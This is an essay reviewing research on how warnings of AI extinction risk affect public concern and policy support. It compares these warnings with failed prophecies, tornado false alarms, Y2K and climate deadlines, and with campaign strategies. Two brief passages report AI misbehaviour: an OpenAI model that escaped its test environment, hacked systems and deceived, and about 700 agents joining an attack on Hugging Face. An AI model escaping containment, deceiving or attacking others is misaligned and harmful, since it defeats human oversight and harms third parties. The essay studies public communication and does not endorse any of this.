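| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The median estimate rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one. Most people (54) kept the same estimate, while 29 raised theirs and six lowered it.

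The rise from 93% to 96% amounts to two or three people. Only about six had not agreed beforehand, so there was almost no room for an increase. The audience was also highly unusual, since people who attend an evening talk about extinction are likely to take the idea seriously. By comparison, 70% of American voters polled in 2023 agreed with the same statement, as did only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

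The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Newcomers may have learned more, or they may have been more eager to agree with the speaker. The surveys were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree but does not remove it. Soares's role as both speaker and study author also matters. Half the audience is missing from the results, and people who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second survey.

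Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so the answers are conditional forecasts. Someone could put the risk at 70% on that assumption and still be confident that governments will intervene, so a higher estimate is not a sign of fatalism. The surveys included no question about whether a law or treaty would help.

*Effective AI Outreach* reports another pilot experiment, which did cover policy. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks, 79% of participants said they were more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. But people who have just read a persuasive text may say out of politeness that it changed their minds. Asking participants about their views before and after the material would be better, and adding a control group would be better still.

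### Support for policy without fear of catastrophe

A warning may have little effect on policy support if people already support the policy for other reasons. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to react to messages as they heard them. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in the first round, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government safety tests, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

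In the first round, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and used deception. Participants found catastrophe much more plausible, and many were horrified. However, Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

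Some participants doubted that rules would work. Liberals worried that companies would break them or that the government would enforce them badly, and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself. Despite their doubts about national regulation, most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

Larger surveys also link perceived risk to support for safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals with randomly varied features. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, and this preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky. Trust in government did not predict support for regulation. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans by Rethink Priorities,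 support for a pause was higher among people who thought AI was more likely to cause extinction within 50 years.

Both findings fit the urgency argument. But neither study manipulated how dangerous people thought AI was, so they show only a correlation between perceived risk and support. People who dislike technology companies, for example, might both fear AI more and want more rules.

### What the studies measured

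| Study | Random control group | Concern | Priority | Policy support | Action | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Yes | Ranked risks | Measured, no results in main text | Petition, no results in main text | No |
| Science Communication experiment | Yes, but no extinction message | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No | People's own predictions | No |
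| Social Change Lab | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | Only through the petition | Willingness and a real petition | Not reported |
| Kestin and Soares | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Effective AI Outreach* | None reported | Self-reported change | Not reported | Self-reported change | Not reported | Not reported |
| Engagious | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Only in discussion |

Hoes and Gilardi's results give some support to the first step of the passivity argument, that warnings make people expect doom. None of these studies tested the next step, that expecting doom makes people think action is useless, which is where the passivity and urgency arguments differ.

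### The missing experiment

A better experiment would vary how frightening the message is and, separately, what it says about whether action can work. Participants would read one of three articles:

- ordinary AI news, with no catastrophe;
- a warning that AI could cause a serious accident, such as shutting down hospitals;
- a warning that AI could cause human extinction.

Each article would have one of three endings. One would omit remedies. Another would cover how safety tests could reduce the danger and how inspectors could enforce them. The last would include the argument that competition between companies and countries makes AI impossible to stop. The researchers would randomly assign people to the nine resulting combinations.

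The ordinary article matters because people who read nothing would differ from the other groups in more than their exposure to doom. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of AI experts that made this kind of comparison by giving one group a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI. All nine groups should also get the same definition of AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey that helped researchers choose a definition, after earlier work showed that the public poorly understood what AI is.

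The ending about inevitability would test the effect of a claim that politicians already hear. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, where industry witnesses often suggested that nobody could prevent AI's development. Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that attempts to pause it were unfeasible, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. The hearings can't show whether the witnesses changed his mind, but an experiment that randomly assigned voters to read the same claim could show whether it affects their views.

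Researchers should first ask participants about several policies, including some that divide the public, such as a pause in AI development. Almost everyone already supports safety standards, so a warning could hardly raise support for them. Researchers should then give participants a chance to take a real action, such as emailing their representative. This step matters because, in experiments with 14,779 people, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no sign that the AI conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most action, such as petition signatures and donations (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026).

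The researchers should ask only after that how likely participants think a catastrophe is without a particular law, how likely they think it is with the law, and whether they think their own email could help pass the law. The first two answers are p0 and p1 in the simple model of support. They would show whether a warning raises the perceived danger, lowers faith in the law, or does both.

The passivity argument predicts that the extinction article will lower support for policy even if it doesn't mention remedies, while the urgency argument predicts that the article will raise support. Witte's model predicts that the article will raise support when it explains a remedy that works and lower it when it says nobody can stop AI. If support falls only when the article says nobody can stop AI, campaigners can warn of extinction without discouraging people, as long as they don't call it inevitable.

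Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group, or about 14,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups. That is roughly the effect of the risk article on support for regulation. Testing whether the ending changes the effect of the extinction article would take about twice as many people, because it compares two differences instead of two groups.

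## What follows when predicted doom does not arrive

Experiments with AI warnings record people's answers within minutes. But a warning that names a date can also have an effect years later, if the date passes without the predicted event. Social scientists call the failure of such a prediction disconfirmation.

When predicted doom does not arrive, people who believed the prediction might abandon it or defend it more fiercely. Everyone else might trust the next warning less, which matters more for policy because most voters are in this group. Studies of believers mostly cover small religious groups, and studies of the public mostly cover weather warnings, so neither is a close match for AI.

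### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed extraterrestrials were sending her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Charles lost his job that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. Members practised a password for their rescuers ("I left my hat at home") and removed all the metal from their clothes.

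Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to be believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes how the members waited at Martin's house for saucers that never came. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted them. The psychologists concluded that the failed prophecy had made committed members more eager to recruit and left their faith as strong as ever.

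They explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two of their beliefs conflict, or when their behaviour conflicts with a belief. People can relieve the discomfort by changing one of the two. Laughead could not get his job back by deciding that the prophecy was false, and nobody could deny that Chicago was dry. It was easier to reinterpret the prophecy, and every new recruit would make the reinterpretation seem more plausible. The psychologists expected this reaction only under five conditions:

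- the person holds the belief with deep conviction;
- they have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo;
- the belief is specific enough for events to refute it;
- events do refute it, and the person recognises this;
- other believers support them afterwards.

AI campaigners who had given up a career because they expected a catastrophe by a certain year could meet all five conditions. If the psychologists were right, these campaigners would become louder and no less certain if that year passed without one.

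### The evidence in Festinger's papers

Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the book's central claims are false. The main evidence is a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers, which contains the researchers' notes.

The psychologists' argument holds only if the group recruited little before 21 December, since otherwise there was no increase to explain. But their notes describe plenty of earlier recruiting. Martin promoted her beliefs to local high school students, and parents complained. Laughead told some visiting teenagers that only 144,000 people would be saved, adding, "that's pretty select, isn't it?" He also wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them published his announcement, but Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*.

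The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who came to sell cemetery plots. On 18 December, after a first promised rescue had failed to arrive, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for over an hour and a half. The psychologists treated the first visit as part of a period of minimal recruiting and the second as a sign of how much effort the group was now making.

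The group broke up soon after the prophecy failed. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership or recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later moved to California and taught new followers as Sister Thedra. They compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defense of the flood prophecy or the Christmas message. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads either recanted or kept promoting the prophecy.

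The researchers influenced what they were observing. Laughead's speech about his sacrifices and Martin's Christmas message, the two most famous signs of persistent faith, both followed prompting by Riecken, one of the psychologists. The group called him "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual status, a belief he encouraged. On the night of the 21st, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken confessed to doubts and asked for help. Laughead replied with a speech about how much he had sacrificed, in which he said, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and began writing the Christmas message.

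The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that the psychologists and their observers made up about a third of the members. One of the five conditions was support from other believers, and the researchers supplied much of that support.

Kelly's evidence about recruiting is hard to dismiss because it comes from people who wanted to find the opposite. The evidence about belief is less conclusive. Martin may have left the flood out of her later teachings because it embarrassed her, whether or not she still believed in it. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks.

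Kelly argues that a general belief in UFOs should not count as continued belief in the prophecy. Festinger and his colleagues suggested only that followers of a failed Christian prophecy should have given up the prophecy, not Christianity itself. By that standard, Martin's followers acted reasonably in abandoning the specific claim that events had refuted.

The same distinction applies to AI. Someone who predicts a catastrophe by a certain year may later drop the date and still expect the catastrophe. Whether that is stubborn depends on why the prediction failed. If AI progressed more slowly than they assumed, their argument that very powerful AI would be dangerous may be unaffected. But if they said that AI with a particular ability would turn against people, and AI with that ability arrived and did not turn against them, their argument was wrong.

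### Cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested the theory in many experiments besides the study of a UFO group, most often by asking people to write an argument against their own opinion. According to the theory, people who feel they chose to do this will experience dissonance and move their opinion towards what they wrote. People who had no choice can blame the experimenter, so their opinion should change less.

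*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this prediction, with 4,898 people recruited by 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In a typical version, some students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees. The experimenter reminded half of them that taking part was voluntary and just told the other half to begin. A third group wrote about topics that a future university committee should study.

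Having a choice made no detectable difference to students' opinions afterwards (d = −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.04). But students who had a choice and argued for higher fees ended up more favourable to them than students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26). Dissonance could explain this difference, but so could ordinary persuasion, because people who spend five minutes thinking of reasons for a policy may find some of them convincing.

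Defenders of the theory object that the "no choice" group still felt fairly free. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 for those the experimenter had reminded. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that in nine earlier studies the group with little choice felt even freer, and researchers still took the results as support for the theory. Many of the earlier studies were also tiny, and the one that the 39 laboratories set out to repeat had ten people in each group. But Sleegers and colleagues agree they have not disproved the theory, since they tested only one method.

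Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, cite an experiment closer to a failed prophecy. Christians read an article reporting that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed the article later expressed a stronger belief in his divinity. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to believe the article, so those who did may already have differed from the others.

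Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also point out that Festinger and his colleagues never predicted that believers would always become more certain, or that the effect would last. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what a movement will do. If a group gives up after a failed prophecy, a defender can always suggest that one of the five conditions was missing.

### Other groups whose predictions failed

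Festinger and his colleagues described a rise in recruiting after a prophecy failed. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, and Kelly disagree about much of the research by others who looked for this pattern, but both conclude that it does not show a general rise.

| Group | What they expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Millerites, United States | Christ's return in 1843, then in 1844 | The founder admitted his mistake; many followers found a new interpretation |
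| Pentecostals studied by Hardyck and Braden | Nuclear war | They reaffirmed their faith but did not recruit more |
| Universal Link, Britain and elsewhere | A visible revelation by Christmas 1967 | They decided it had happened spiritually |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | The end of the world, on several dates including 1975 | The organisation survived, but recruiting suffered |
| Baha'i group studied by Balch and colleagues | An apocalypse | The group became smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic |

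The roughly 50,000 Millerites followed William Miller, who used the Bible to calculate when Christ would return. When Christ had not come by 22 October 1844, Miller confessed his error. Some followers set new dates, and Melton reports that fewer people accepted them after each disappointment.

A lasting explanation came from a group in Port Gibson, New York, who had spent the day waiting in Hiram Edson's barn. The next day, Edson concluded that 22 October had been the right date, but that the event had taken place in heaven, where Christ had entered the inner part of a temple. Nobody could check this. The followers who accepted it became the Seventh-day Adventists, who now number in the millions.

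Melton calls this process spiritualisation, in which believers replace a visible event that failed to happen with an invisible one they believe did. It usually goes with reaffirmation, in which members turn to each other for support instead of seeking converts. For example, about 135 of the Pentecostals went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed 42 days. A few hours after they came out, their leader asked whether they had had victory, and they answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" They reread their prophecies and decided that God had never named a date for the attack, but had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world.

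Kelly cites the same study as a case where conviction did not last. Melton's account shows that the Pentecostals still had faith when they came out. But people who have just spent six weeks underground together may be especially keen to agree that it was worthwhile, so what they said that day is weak evidence of what they believed a year later.

### Do such groups usually survive?

Melton thinks that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups. A group also has rituals, friendships and broader beliefs, so it can survive a failed prediction. In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the research and concluded that many groups do survive, though he warned against relying too much on the case of Martin's group.

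Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups most often end after their prophecies fail. He argues that scholars have missed this because of survivorship bias, meaning they drew conclusions from the groups that lasted long enough to be noticed.

Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, and 80 of them dissolve within a year of the prediction failing. Decades later, a historian can easily find the 20 survivors, which have members, buildings and websites. Most of the others left nothing behind, so the historian finds only ten of them. The historian has 30 cases, 20 of which survived, and concludes that two-thirds of groups survive a failed prophecy, when only one in five did.

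Kelly also disputes individual cases. Kelly says that two of Melton's five examples of survival broke up immediately, one lost many members, and one met a fate that nobody can verify. Dawson counted the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, a Canadian group, as a survivor although his own source reported that it was defunct. Melton and Dawson both counted Martin's group as a survivor.

This is a good reason to doubt that groups usually survive, but a group can also end for reasons unrelated to its prophecy. Kelly notes that UFO clubs in the 1950s often lasted only a few months even when they predicted nothing, because members quarrelled or lost interest. According to Religion Watch's *Findings & Footnotes*, a book on how religions die lists failed prophecies alongside poor leadership, lack of money and failure to pass the faith on to children. To measure the effect of a failed prophecy, researchers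 would have to compare groups that made one with similar groups that did not.

Kelly finds that groups fare better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they rely on one person's revelations. This makes sense because a Millerite could decide that Miller had misread the Bible and still trust the Bible, while Martin's followers had no other authority to rely on.

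On this point, the AI safety movement is more like the Millerites than like Martin's group. Its members rely on published arguments and experiments, disagree about dates, and would still have reasons for concern if a famous forecaster were wrong. So a missed date probably would not end the movement. But it probably would not bring in many new supporters either, since the groups in these studies mostly turned inward or shrank.

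### False alarms

People who never believed a prediction have nothing to defend when it fails, but they may lose trust in whoever made it. Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours ignored him when a real wolf came.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying what follows when a predicted disaster does not arrive. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12–29% more deaths. They controlled for tornado strength and other factors, but areas with many false alarms may still differ in ways they could not measure.

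Surveys cast some doubt on the explanation. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. People's estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, which also did not predict whether they took shelter. If residents don't know how many false alarms they have had, it is hard to see how those alarms could have made them complacent. However, the survey relied on what people said they did, and deaths are a more reliable measure.

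In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants received advice that sometimes recommended salt when no frost came, and the researchers varied how often this happened. Participants made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low, and lowering the rate slightly made no clear difference. They followed the advice more often, and decided better, when the forecast also gave the probability of frost.

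A warning can be justified even if the predicted disaster doesn't happen. If being caught by a tornado is 100 times as bad as taking shelter, people should take shelter whenever the risk is above 1%, and most of the time nothing will happen. The same reasoning justifies precautions against AI that impose little burden, such as reporting rules, even if the danger is unlikely. It is harder to apply to a worldwide halt to AI development, because a false alarm would do far more harm and the public would have more reason to resent it.

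AI has already had something like a false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up GPT-2 when AI companies describe a new model as dangerous. But OpenAI had given a reason for caution rather than predicted disaster, and people did later use more capable models to produce fake news and spam.

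People also get more chances to learn from weather warnings than from AI warnings. Someone in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and see the result within an hour. A person who hears that AI could cause human extinction may wait decades without finding out whether the warning was right.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, experts warned that this could disrupt banks, power stations and air traffic. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting the faulty code. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

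The Y2K bug was real. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a computer that had not been properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Programmers had found and repaired many other faults before they could do harm.

Sceptics answered that countries such as Italy also had few serious problems, though they had prepared much less than the United States and Britain. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary, but not that all of it was, since Italian companies used many of the same programs as American ones and benefited from the corrections that suppliers had already made. They also relied less on computers and could fix some faults after they appeared.

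People still disagree about whether the warning about the year 2000 problem was right, even though it was unusually easy to judge afterwards. Everyone knew the date, the cause was simple, and engineers could test a program by setting its clock forward. A dispute about an AI catastrophe that never came would be much harder to settle.

### Climate deadlines

Climate warnings often include a date by which people must act. Audiences can easily mistake it for the date of the disaster.

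In 1989, Noel Brown of the United Nations Environment Programme warned that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if governments did not reverse global warming by 2000. He meant that after 2000 it would be too late to prevent the flooding, but critics still cite his warning as a prediction that countries would be under water by then. Brown was probably wrong about the deadline, because people can still limit how far the seas rise, but the fact that countries were still above water in 2000 does not refute his warning.

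In 2018, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. News reports turned this into "12 years to save the planet". The panel had not said that the planet would be lost in 2030, or that later efforts would be useless.

A deadline may persuade people to act quickly before it arrives, but it can do harm in two ways after it passes. People who took it for a prediction of disaster have a reason to distrust the next warning, and people who took it for the last chance to act have a reason to become fatalists. Someone who believed in 2018 that the world had 12 years to act, and who sees emissions still high in 2030, could reasonably conclude that it is too late.

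AI campaigners face this risk if they say governments must act before a certain year. Unlike warming, extinction would have a point of no return, but any year given for it would be a guess.

### Dated forecasts about AI

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are different from forecasts of catastrophe, and many recent capability forecasts were too cautious. Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of these in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

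Older forecasts sometimes predicted change too early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still needed radiologists five years later.

Accurate forecasts of AI capability make it more plausible that AI could become more intelligent than people, but not that it would then kill them. Rapid progress may even make warnings of catastrophe look wrong to the public, because each year people see more powerful AI and no catastrophe. But campaigners such as Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about systems that do not exist yet.

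Most forecasts of extinction either have no date or give a probability for a long period. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10% within a decade. That estimate could still have been reasonable if nothing has happened by 2036, because he did not say extinction was likely. One of the few forecasts with a nearer date is a bet from 2017. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front, since Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

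*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over programming in 2027 and quickly becomes superintelligent. In one ending, the companies keep racing and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, they slow down and people survive.

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his estimate was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". He said he and his co-authors had expected a date later than 2027 even when they published. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. That headline could easily remind readers of the Millerites setting new dates.

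The comparison is only partly fair. Miller's followers changed the date after it had passed, while Kokotajlo changed his more than a year before 2027, in response to evidence about how fast AI was improving, as forecasters should. A later date also doesn't always mean that the original forecast was too bold. Todd's review found that most forecasters over the same period had expected too little progress. But the title *AI 2027* makes an uncertain estimate look like a fixed date. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, people who remember only the title may count the whole scenario as a failed prophecy, even though one of its two endings was a warning about what to avoid.

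### Why a successful warning looks wrong

If people act on a conditional warning and the danger passes, nobody sees the predicted harm. In the Bible, for example, Jonah's prediction that Nineveh would be destroyed failed because its people heeded him.

Suppose a campaigner warns that AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people in the next ten years, and that a law would reduce the chance to 2%. An observer initially gives a 50% chance that the campaigner is right and a 50% chance that there is no danger. Ten years pass without a disaster. The table shows how confident the observer should now be that the campaigner was right, and does the same for a bolder campaigner who put the risk without the law at 95%.

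| Risk without the law, according to the campaigner | If the government passed the law | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 44% |
| 95% | 49% | 5% |

If the government passes the law, the quiet decade is almost no evidence for either side, because campaigners and sceptics would both have expected it. Supporters can still say the law worked, and opponents that it was never needed. If the government does nothing, the quiet decade counts slightly against the cautious campaigner and very heavily against the bold one. Real audiences are unlikely to weigh the evidence this carefully, and may treat both campaigners as equally wrong.

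Voters already seem to undervalue prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. A government that prevented an AI disaster might therefore get little credit, and could lose support if people saw its rules as a response to a false alarm.

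False prophets can also claim to have prevented a disaster. Martin's Christmas message, for example, credited her group with saving the world from the flood. The programmers who worked on the year 2000 problem had a better case because they could show what the faulty code did when they set the clock forward and compare it with the corrected version. To show that AI rules had worked, regulators would need similar evidence, such as records of dangerous behaviour that inspectors found in a model before its release and that the developer then corrected.

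## Ways of communicating AI risk

People who want stronger rules on AI disagree about how much to say about human extinction. Some state the danger bluntly, others start with AI's effects on jobs and children, and a third group presents catastrophe as one of several risks that safety standards can reduce. Some critics think people should stop talking about extinction.

### Stating the extinction risk plainly

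MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most powerful AI systems worldwide. MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy for achieving this, which is to tell people directly that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their children. It gives three reasons:

- many other organisations already send a milder message, although people who work there often agree with MIRI in private;
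- audiences are tired of political manipulation and can tell when it is happening;
- a worldwide halt is so drastic that politicians will support it only if they understand how serious the danger is.

The point about drastic measures is the most persuasive, because a politician who thinks AI poses a moderate risk has little reason to support a halt and will probably give it up for a weaker measure.

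MIRI mainly wants to reach policymakers and their advisers, and it cares about voters largely because politicians do. The tests in which messages about extinction did badly used members of the public, so they only partly assess this strategy, since a message that fails to persuade most voters could still persuade a senator.

The evidence that blunt warnings about AI persuade policymakers is mostly anecdotal. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes asking roughly seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. But people can praise a book without supporting its proposals. Soares adds that most elected officials declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. In a later appeal for donations,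 MIRI said it still needed to hire someone to measure which messages work.

Some people worry that warning bluntly about extinction makes even modest laws harder to pass. Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend of his who helped draft the bill thought the veto proved this advice wrong, because a slightly less controversial bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a promising industry, since nobody who expected extinction would ask only for annual safety reports. His description understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Soares accepts that the veto fits both explanations.

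### Leading with jobs and children

Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations recommend starting with harms that people already worry about. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials decide the outcome, and that this currently favours the AI industry. Campaigners therefore need public pressure, and it is easier to build on an existing worry than to create one. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

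Trippenbach and colleagues also compare Google searches. Few people searched for "AI extinction", even after researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement. Far more searched for "AI suicide" in August 2025, when the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This suggests that a personal tragedy can make people think about regulation, although we can't tell from their searches which laws they want, if any.

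Support won on jobs or children may not extend to measures against loss of control, meaning a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this. They hope that a scandal over suicides will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that regulators can later use against catastrophic risks, but they warn that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. How much a law would help depends on its content:

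| Law | Near harm it addresses | Help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | Harm to children | None |
| Retraining for displaced workers | Unemployment | None |
| Safety tests before release | Dangerous advice to users | Some, but too late if a system escapes during development |
| Legal liability | Injuries and deaths | Some, though nobody could sue after extinction |
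| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden safety problems | Some, because employees may notice the danger first |

Systems have already escaped during development. *Do not accept*, a MIRI campaign website, cites a report that during a test, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. A rule that applied only to a model's release would not have prevented the attack.

Soares makes this objection and three others in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* The first is that campaigners who hide their main worry are being dishonest, and that people notice. The second is that hiding it is probably unnecessary, because some officials already worry about superintelligence. The third is that there may be too little time to move people gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

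Campaigners who talk about jobs are not being dishonest if they sincerely care about them, or if they also mention long-term risk. In June 2026, for example, MIRI introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs and privacy, hoping to interest readers in long-term risk (*Announcing*, 2026).

Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* combines the two in a declaration that covers jobs, childhood and faith, and calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. However, the short statement beside the signature form mentions dignity, work and relationships but not the ban, so a politician could reasonably doubt that everyone who signed wants a ban.

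### Presenting catastrophe as one risk among several

Another approach is to treat catastrophe as an extreme case of a familiar problem. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests explaining that AI safety is about technology working as intended, with potentially much higher stakes, and avoiding terms such as "existential risk" and "the alignment problem". The organisation's 2023 statement on extinction likewise put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

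Comparing AI to bridges and medicines points to remedies that people already trust. Most people know that engineers inspect bridges and regulators test medicines, so they can imagine safety standards for AI without first accepting an argument about superintelligence. Such standards are also far more popular than a pause in AI development.

Bridges and medicines became safer partly because people learned from accidents. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would survive to learn from the first superintelligence that escaped human control, so comparing AI to bridges and medicines makes the problem sound easier than it is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is much less likely, or would happen gradually, can use the comparison honestly.

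An off-switch might appeal to both groups. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses this term for the monitoring and chain of command that governments would need to halt dangerous AI development quickly. MIRI hopes an off-switch will attract broader support than a ban because it would also help with smaller accidents.

### Avoiding talk of extinction

Some critics want to drop extinction from public debate. In March 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that regulators should focus on the harm companies already do, for example by exploiting workers. Politicians have limited time, and a company may prefer a debate about hypothetical systems to one about its current products.

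In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about catastrophe did not make people much less concerned about present harms, which counts against part of this argument. But the experiments tested ordinary readers, and legislators could still be distracted. The bigger disagreement is about whether extinction is a real possibility. Anyone who thinks it is would be keeping quiet about the worst outcome by leaving it out, though leaving it out makes sense to someone who considers it fanciful.

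### Conditions and remedies

Campaigners who mention extinction can state a remedy at the same time. The campaign group ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, states the risk in its headline and the remedy, a ban on superintelligence, in the next line, then gives a link for people who want to take action.

The campaign *Do not accept* imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. One term is that AI "will very likely kill everyone", and another is that companies can't stop because someone else might build it first. The words "You don't have to accept this" appear after each term. The campaign therefore directly challenges the belief that nobody can slow AI down.

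In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) objects that the campaign's film never explains why superintelligence would kill people. This is one forum user's opinion, but viewers need to understand how the danger arises to judge whether a treaty would prevent it.

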